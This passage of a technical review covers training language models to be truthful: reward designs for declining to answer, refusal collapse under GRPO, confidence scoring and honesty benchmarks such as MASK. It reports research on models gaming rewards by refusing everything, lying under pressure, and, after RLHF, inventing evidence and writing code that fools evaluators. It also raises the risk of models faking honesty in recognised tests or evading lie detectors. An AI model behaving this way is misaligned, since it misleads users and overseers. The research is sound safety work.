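The first term in the brackets comes from the reward. The second comes from the KL penalty, which pulls v back towards its starting value v<sub>0</sub>. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, so both effects are about 250 times weaker in the second case.

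The KL penalty weakens because it averages over the current model's responses. If the model no longer answers, losing its answers hardly affects that average. Che and colleagues show that the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's responses, would keep the model answering some of the time. Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses the other direction.

This does no harm if the model decides separately for each question, since v still rises wherever answering has a positive average score. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyze, a collapse requires three conditions:

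- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below k/(1 + k).
- The questions share the parameters that determine whether the model answers, and the signal they share has a limited range. Discouraging answers to hard questions then also discourages answers to easy ones.
- Declining is an action that the model samples during training.

Suppose k is 3, and the model would be right on 90% of its easy questions and 30% of its hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Answering an easy question then gives an average reward of 0.6, and answering a hard one gives −1.8. The average reward per question is −0.6 if the model answers everything, 0 if it declines everything, and 0.3 if it answers only the easy questions. As the model answers less of everything, a developer sees the average reward rise steadily from −0.6 towards 0, while coverage, the share of questions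 the model answers, falls towards zero. Che and colleagues prove that the gap between the average reward and 0 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

The KL penalty is also too small to keep the model in the example from declining every question. If the model initially answers 88% of the time, always declining has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1, from the initial model. With β at 0.01, the penalty is only 0.02, while always declining raises the average reward by 0.53.

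### Silence on questions the model can answer

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions chosen so that the model could not gain reward by answering every one. The model's first token had to mark either an answer or a refusal, so they could read off the exact probability that it would answer. They measured this probability on 500 other questions that the model usually got right.

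The median probability of answering easy questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%, which showed that penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

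In a single run with a 7B model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began to answer again. Such recoveries are possible under the theory but may take an extremely long time. Both models belong to the same family, and neither could refuse in its own words, as an ordinary assistant does.

TruthRL shows that the conditions don't always lead a model to decline every question. Che and colleagues suggest that its training data may not have met the condition on average accuracy, which is plausible for the Llama model with documents. But Wei and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen model without documents, which was wrong more often than right before training. After training, it was right on 24.9% of CRAG questions and wrong on 8.7%, an average score of 0.16. If it had been learning to decline everything, its average score would have risen toward 0 but stayed negative, so it must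 have learned to separate the questions it could answer from at least some of the others.

### How group normalization changes the penalty

GRPO can also erase the penalty that developers chose. Suppose one response in a group of G answers and the others all decline. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −k and G − 1 zeros. Their mean is −k/G, their standard deviation is k√(G − 1)/G, and the advantage of the wrong answer is

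$$\frac{-k+k/G}{k\sqrt{G-1}/G}=-\sqrt{G-1}$$

The penalty k cancels. A right answer in the same position gets +√(G − 1), so the average push towards answering is proportional to p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. The model therefore learns a threshold of 50%, regardless of the one the developers intended.

With a penalty of k = 4.5, for example, the model should decline any question it has less than an 82% chance of getting right. But when answers are rare in a group, normalization trains it to answer questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right. When answers are common, the intended penalty takes effect again and trains the model to decline these questions. Che and colleagues calculate that the model ends up answering them about once per group, so the group size determines how often it answers. They confirmed that the penalty has no effect when answers are rare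 by training a very small decision module on top of a fixed Qwen model, with k at 1, 4 and 9. TruthRL avoids the problem because its penalty is already 1.

### Adapting the reward to the question

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer. If any of the model's sampled answers to a question is correct, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and refusals both earn −1. If none is correct, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. To avoid early collapse, a first stage of training uses an ordinary correctness reward for half of the questions. Using that reward for every question in the first stage eliminated refusals, and the second stage couldn't bring them back because there were none left to reward.

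| Training on Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5% |
| Correctness only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0% | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5% |

KARL's models gave more right answers than those trained with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that penalizes excessive refusals. If wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, KARL scores higher than TruthRL's reward with Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

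The extra errors occur because KARL's rule often favors a guess that is probably wrong over a refusal. Suppose a group has eight samples and the other seven all name a year for the railway station, each with a 30% chance of being right. All seven are wrong only 8% of the time, so a refusal receives an average reward of −0.84, while another guess receives −0.40. Under these assumptions, guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 20%, and larger groups lower that threshold.

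*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from TruthRL's rewards, calculates GRPO's advantages, and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each refusal, where p̂ is the share of attempts that were correct. This term is positive when most attempts fail and negative when most succeed, so the threshold for refusing stays at 50%, but the push toward or away from refusing becomes stronger.

Suppose one sample in a group of eight is right, three are wrong and four decline. The ordinary advantages are 1.89 for the right answer, −1.13 for each wrong one and 0.38 for each refusal. TIAR raises the advantage of each refusal to 0.88. Raising the reward for refusals from 0 to 0.5 before normalization instead would cut the right answer's advantage to 1.26, weakening the signal for a rare success. When Pan and colleagues tried this second approach, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

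The gains from TIAR are small. By a measure that combines missed and unwarranted refusals, it beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of the 31 test sets in AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. With one training run per method, this result is hard to distinguish from chance.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's success rate on every question before training begins, and give a larger reward for refusing questions it usually gets wrong. During training, they lower this reward if the model refuses more often than expected. After this training, an agent that had first learned to search from examples refused 19.2% of questions. Its accuracy over all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%.

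### Learning confidence and declining later

Che and colleagues' remedy is to never let the model decline during training. It answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, as in RLCR. Developers apply the confidence threshold k/(1 + k) only after deployment, so they can change k without retraining. During training, the model therefore can't avoid a penalty by declining, and the gradient for its confidence doesn't vanish as it would if answers became rare.

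One recommendation is to give correctness more weight than the Brier term in the reward. RLCR weights them equally, which removes the incentive to improve an answer when its chance of being right and the reported confidence are both 0.

On the same mixture of questions that had led the 1.5B model to stop answering, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, again in one run. But the researchers used a simple probe to read confidence from the model's internal activity, and did not test confidence written as text. A model has to sample written confidence, just as it has to sample a refusal, and Wang and colleagues found with RLCR that training has little effect on values the model rarely writes. Written confidence may therefore bring back part of the problem.

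Wu and colleagues reached the same design after trying another one. They first put the threshold t in the prompt and varied it during training, but changing t hardly affected the model's refusals, and the model declined too often even when t was 0. They then had the model state a confidence q and applied every possible threshold to it.

To keep the scores within limits, they give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it is still better to answer when p is above t. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model answers at every threshold below q and declines at every threshold above it, so its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

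$$\int_0^q(2z-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2qz-q^2=z-(q-z)^2$$

This is exactly RLCR's reward. It is proper because any misreport leads to the wrong decision at some thresholds. If the model's true chance of being correct is 0.7 and it states 0.9, it answers at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where it should decline. This lowers its average reward by 0.04, the square of the gap. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a reward similar to the logarithmic score.

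Wu and colleagues used the formula above to train a 4B Qwen model on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, the model's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary correctness training. Its accuracy was also slightly higher (39.5% compared with 36.1%).

### How well large commercial models decline

Wu and colleagues also asked commercial models from 2025 to give a confidence level with each answer on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. The table shows what would happen if each model declined whenever its stated confidence was below 50%. A decision is good if the model answers correctly or declines a question it would have answered incorrectly. The last column, calculated from the first, gives the share of good decisions if the model declined every question.

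| Model | Correct if it always answers | Good decisions at 50% threshold | Good decisions if it always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by Wu and colleagues | 5.8% | 54.0% | 94.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, but the threshold hardly helped because preventing a wrong answer almost always meant losing a right one too. GPT-5's confidence was far more useful. The small Qwen model improved greatly from 14.2% before training, which is encouraging because it was trained only on mathematics. Even so, it would have done much better by declining every question.

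Pan and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on AbstentionBench. On questions with a false premise, such as one about the rules that all artificial intelligences follow, Gemini 3 declined 66.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.6%. The order reversed on questions whose answers may have changed since training, with Claude declining 73.2% of those it should have, GPT-5.2 35.7% and Gemini 3 19.6%. A model's willingness to decline one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its willingness to decline another. A small Llama model judged the replies, and in earlier checks it had agreed with people 82.3% of the time.

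Neither study reports a full breakdown of correct, wrong and declined answers, and developers have since released newer models. Che and colleagues cite a broader result from AA-Omniscience, a 2025 knowledge benchmark that tested more than 36 frontier models. At least 33 of them scored below zero under a rule that subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

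### Declining without an answer key

A program can recognize "I don't know" without an answer key, but it needs one to penalize wrong answers. TruthRL, KARL, TIAR and the methods of Zhang, Wu, Che and their colleagues all compare answers with a reference. Rewarding refusals without penalizing errors would just teach a model to refuse. To use these rewards when the correct answers are unknown, developers need some other sign that the model should decline.

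Researchers can write questions that have no answer, so that declining is correct by design. Zhang and colleagues mixed such questions into their agent's training and tested it on ordinary ones. When unanswerable questions made up 30% of the training set, an agent without earlier search training learned to refuse far too often. It refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent that had already learned to search refused only 1.8% and had learned almost nothing about refusing. At best, this method teaches a model to notice what is wrong with a question. That would help with the question about the rules for all artificial intelligences, but not with the one about the railway station, where the question is fine and the model just doesn't know the answer.

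Disagreement among a model's own samples is a more direct sign of ignorance. Pan and colleagues describe a method by An and Xu (2025) that groups sampled answers by meaning and compares the sizes of the groups with a fixed threshold. If half of the samples date the station to 1874 and the rest name other years, a threshold above 50% would correctly favor declining. However, developers can't simply replace the answer key in the adaptive rewards with the majority answer. At least one attempt always matches the majority, so KARL's rule would count every question as answerable and always penalize declining. And because the samples come from the model being trained, it can avoid declining by making its answers agree.

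For a model with a search tool, developers could reward declining when the search finds no document that supports an answer. Zhang and colleagues note that agents rewarded only for correct answers tend to invent answers when retrieval fails, but their own reward still depends on reference answers. A reward based on failed retrieval would teach the agent to report the limits of its search rather than the limits of its knowledge. Like a reward for source support, it would discourage the agent from giving a useful interest rate forecast or a correct date that appears only in an archive.

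The knuckle-cracking misconception could pass all of these checks, because the question is well formed, and the model's samples and the retrieved pages may share the error. Each check would then reward the model for giving a false answer.

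## Telling truthfulness from its appearance

A reward for declining can halve a model's wrong answers without teaching it anything about the questions it still answers. Several other changes can improve a truthfulness score in a similar way, and only some of them make the model more truthful. Five are worth separating:

- The model learns a fact. It used to date the railway station to 1874 and now gives the correct year, 1871. It is more truthful but no more honest, because it said what it believed both times.
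- The model says what it already knew. It knows that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but used to agree with users who claimed otherwise. When it stops doing so, it becomes more honest, and more truthful as well because its belief is correct.
- The model reports its uncertainty better. It still answers 1874, but adds that it is only 50% sure. This is more honest if the model really is that unsure. The date is as wrong as before, so truthfulness improves only in that the model no longer presents a guess as a fact.
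- The model says less. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, a model that declines to give a date is truthful, but the user learns nothing about the station. Declining is honest if the model doesn't know the date. If it does know, "I don't know" is false.
- The model becomes more convincing. It still answers 1874, but now cites an invented local newspaper, and more graders accept the answer. This is neither truthful nor honest.

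### Comparing models at equal coverage

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It is right on 450 of the 500 answers it is most confident in, 100 of the next 250, and 50 of the last 250. Training then teaches it to decline those last 250 questions and changes nothing else.

Wrong answers fall by half, from 400 to 200. Accuracy on the questions the model answers rises from 60% to 73.3%, and TruthRL's score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, rises from 20 to 35. But a developer could have achieved the same results without training by discarding the original model's 250 least confident answers, because both models have an accuracy of 73.3% when they answer 75% of the questions.

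The table compares this model with two that did improve. One learned to recognize more of its errors, so the 250 questions it declines include 230 that it would have got wrong. The other learned the answers to 50 questions that it used to get wrong with low confidence, and is now confident about them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy at 75% coverage | Accuracy at full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
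| Before training | 600 | 400 | 0 | 73.3% | 60% |
| Declines its least confident answers | 550 | 200 | 250 | 73.3% | 60% |
| Recognizes more of its errors | 580 | 170 | 250 | 77.3% | 60% |
| Learns 50 answers | 650 | 350 | 0 | 77.3% | 65% |

The last two models look the same at 75% coverage, and only testing at full coverage shows which one can answer more questions correctly. That test requires making a model answer questions it would otherwise decline. Che and colleagues did this with a model that had almost stopped answering, and found that it could still give the correct answers.

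Accuracy figures can hide differences in coverage, the share of questions a model answers, even in studies that aren't about declining to answer. When Xu and colleagues tested four models with misleading context, they calculated accuracy only over the questions each model answered and reported coverage separately. One model, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, tended to decline questions when it knew little about neighboring facts. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell by 22.6% where it knew little about neighboring facts and by 11.3% where it knew them well. The gap might have been wider if the model had answered every question.

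The same comparison works for long answers, using the number of claims instead of coverage. Training with Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward for avoiding contradictions removed more than half of the claims from a model's biographies but almost none of the correct ones. To find out how much of this was due to training, a developer could have the original model delete its least confident claims until its biographies contained as few claims as the trained model's, then count the correct claims that remained.

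### Whether the knowledge is new

A gain at full coverage could mean that the model has learned something or that it has started to say what it already knew. Developers usually test for learning with labeled questions withheld from training. This works well in mathematics, where a method learned on one problem applies to others. It also avoids a weakness of several label-free experiments, which trained and tested a model on the same questions.

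Isolated facts are different, because training on other stations' opening dates can't teach a model when this one opened. If a model without a search tool gets better at dating stations that weren't in its training questions, it must be making better use of what it learned in pretraining. A developer can check this by asking the original model many times in neutral wording. If 30% of its answers were already 1871, training has made an answer the model already knew more frequent.

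### Confidence on new subjects

If a model has become better at reporting its uncertainty, its stated confidence should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC measures this, but a model can get a good AUROC just by learning which subjects are difficult. The earlier model that stated 90% on half of its questions and 30% on the other half had an AUROC of 0.81. If those halves were geography and medicine, its AUROC within each subject would be only 0.5, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which medical answers to trust.

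A test of whether a model recognizes its own ignorance should use subjects that were not in the training data and calculate AUROC separately for each one. Suppose law is one of those subjects, and a model states 90% confidence in every answer but is right only half the time. Its calibration error is 0.40 and its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. A model that had learned to recognize its own ignorance might still be too confident overall, but it would be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A developer could correct the overconfidence with a small labeled sample, but no such adjustment can separate answers to which the model assigns the same confidence.

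### Comparing statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model says what it believes, which the three comparisons above don't show. For example, it counts a lie if a model denies the arthritis claim when asked neutrally but makes that claim in an advertisement for a hand brace. To establish what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no questions, add two related ones. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A judge model identifies what each reply asserts. When people labeled 150 examples, their results agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, so differences of a few points between models may mean little.

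In the original tests, models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Honesty scores have since risen considerably. The top score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, was 96.1% in September 2025 and is 96.3% in a later, undated version, Scale Labs' *MASK*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's models, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises, like the one in the question about rules for all artificial intelligences, 80.0% of the time.

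These honesty scores are less impressive than they look, because they are 100% minus the share of lies and so count evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief as honest. Scale Labs puts these two groups together at about 25% to 35% of responses. If that still holds for the best models, a score of 96% means that the model stated its belief under pressure in 61% to 71% of cases. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, objects that models can therefore raise their scores by becoming more evasive or less consistent. It also warns that a sufficiently capable model could recognize the fictional scenarios and pretend to be honest in them.

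Ren and colleagues defend the benchmark's rule on evasion because a model that always evades never asserts a falsehood. But they acknowledge that the rule also excuses lies of omission, which can mislead the user just as badly. A developer who used this comparison as a training reward would have to deal with both evasion and lies of omission, or the model could earn the reward by never committing to an answer.

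Some dishonesty can be removed without teaching a model anything new. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, the honesty score of a small Llama 2 model rose by 12.2% and that of a larger one by 8.8%. Changing the models' internal activity to resemble their activity when instructed to be honest raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Both models still lied in many cases.

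Models can also admit afterwards that they lied. After each of GPT-4o's replies, the researchers asked whether the reply had been truthful, wording the question to remove the pressure. When evasive replies were left out, GPT-4o's admissions and denials agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time.

Developers could try to train models to make such confessions. If they reward the confession separately from the original answer, admitting a lie does not reduce the reward for telling it. This training might therefore reveal lies without preventing them. It would not reveal sincere mistakes, because a model that believes the arthritis claim would not confess to lying about it.

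### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A model is most likely to become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward comes from human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using evaluators who didn't know the correct answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

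The researchers trained the first model with two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the coding model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after |
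|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose each time, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Evaluators made at least as much effort after the models were trained, using the full three minutes in the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read. One of these passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's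 program.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in this experiment. Its code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models never received the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When the reviewers reran the training with the general reward model, the model being trained learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

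Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to a newer Llama model and the reward model, and had the Llama model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the setup. However, they repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found milder truncation in the programming task, where the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, but didn't retrain the model for that task.

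These corrections make the study weak evidence about ordinary training on human feedback, where developers would normally give the model and the reward model the text they need. But the faulty setup resembles training without ground truth. The model usually couldn't find the answer, the reward model couldn't check it, and training improved only the arguments. When the reviewers made the answer available to both, approval and accuracy rose together. This suggests that the risk of making a model more convincing without making it more accurate depends on how much of the relevant evidence the model and its grader can use.

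Human approval can also favor statements that mislead without being false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After training on human feedback, the share of replies that received the highest satisfaction rating rose 48%, to more than 80%. All four kinds also became more common in a simulated marketplace.

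To tell whether a model has become more convincing when it is wrong, developers need questions with known answers and evaluators who can't see those answers. The most useful figure is the share of the model's wrong answers that evaluators approve. If that share rises, the model has become more convincing in this way, even if it has also become more accurate.

Looking inside the model may not remove the need for evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a probe that could almost perfectly identify faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them (an AUROC of 99.3%). On their own trained model, it was little better than chance. A probe that catches deliberate sabotage may not catch errors that training has made more persuasive, perhaps because nothing in the model marks them as errors. Rewarding a model for passing a lie detector may make it more honest, or it may teach the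 model to lie in ways the detector misses.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Almost all of these tests need correct answers, so researchers can run them only on questions that someone can already answer. Extending the results to questions without known answers is an inference, and how safe it is depends on why the answers are missing.

The railway station requires only a small inference. An archivist could look up 200 stations chosen at random from a hundred thousand to estimate the model's accuracy on all of them to within about 7 percentage points. For the interest rate, developers can save the model's forecasts and score them next year. Misconceptions are harder to test, because the test set has to include beliefs that most people hold but that someone has checked. If ordinary graders labeled a random sample, they would mark some false answers as correct because they share the misconceptions.

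Nobody can label a sample of questions that are beyond everyone's ability. Experiments that hide known labels are only a substitute, and the labels can still influence the method. Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose both which end of a probe's direction means "true" and which layer of the network their probes read. They also compared each method with versions that had access to the labels. This comparison measures how much accuracy is lost without supervision on those datasets, but not how much would be lost on questions nobody can answer.

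Label-free methods may do worse on questions that nobody has settled. When people know an answer, they have usually written it down, so it may be in the pretraining data of both the model and its peers, and the writers of any retrieved pages may have seen it too. Agreement among these sources is then a fairly good sign of truth. On an unsettled question, the same sources may contain only a popular guess that nobody has corrected. Shared errors would then be more common, and tests on known answers would overstate how reliable label-free signals are on unsettled questions.

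Peer prediction offers a counterargument. Qiu and colleagues note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often predict others' mistakes, while someone who fails can't predict the solution. If this also holds for models, a better-informed model could earn a higher score even when no person can check its answer. But this requires the expert that calculates the score to be able to use the better answer to predict the mistakes. Their own results also give reason for doubt, because higher-scoring models tended to be less accurate on general knowledge.

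MASK's honesty score compares a model's statements with its beliefs and never uses the correct answer. Developers could therefore run it on an unsolved scientific question, provided the model answers consistently when asked neutrally. A contradiction would show that the model doesn't say what it believes, but agreement wouldn't show that the belief is true.

### The signals compared

The table includes human approval as a comparison for the label-free signals. It lists scoring rules and rewards for declining alongside the answer key they normally require. Each test in the last column needs at least some questions with known answers.

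| Signal | Information about the world it adds | False or empty behavior that also scores well | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Whatever the raters know or look up | Convincing arguments for wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that evaluators approve |
| Scoring rule for stated confidence | None beyond the recorded outcomes | Stating the average success rate every time | AUROC within each new subject |
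| Scoring forecasts against later events | What actually happened | Repeating how often such events usually happen, or finding leaked outcomes | Comparison with that base rate on events that are still in the future |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | None | Giving one final answer to every question | Accuracy on withheld labeled questions |
| Consistency across related questions | None, though a contradiction reveals an error | Repeating the same false or vague answer in every wording | Accuracy on withheld questions, with and without evidence that corrects a false belief |
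| Coherence of a whole set of labels | None beyond what the model learned in pretraining | Labels that follow a more conspicuous feature, such as political leaning | Checked questions on which that feature and the truth disagree |
| Peer prediction | What other models know | Repeating a false belief that the peers share | Checked questions that most of the peers get wrong |
| Support from retrieved sources | What the documents contain | Making a few safe claims, or repeating the documents' errors | Correct claims at equal length, checked against independent sources |
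| Reward for declining | None beyond the answer key | Declining everything | Accuracy at equal coverage, including full coverage |
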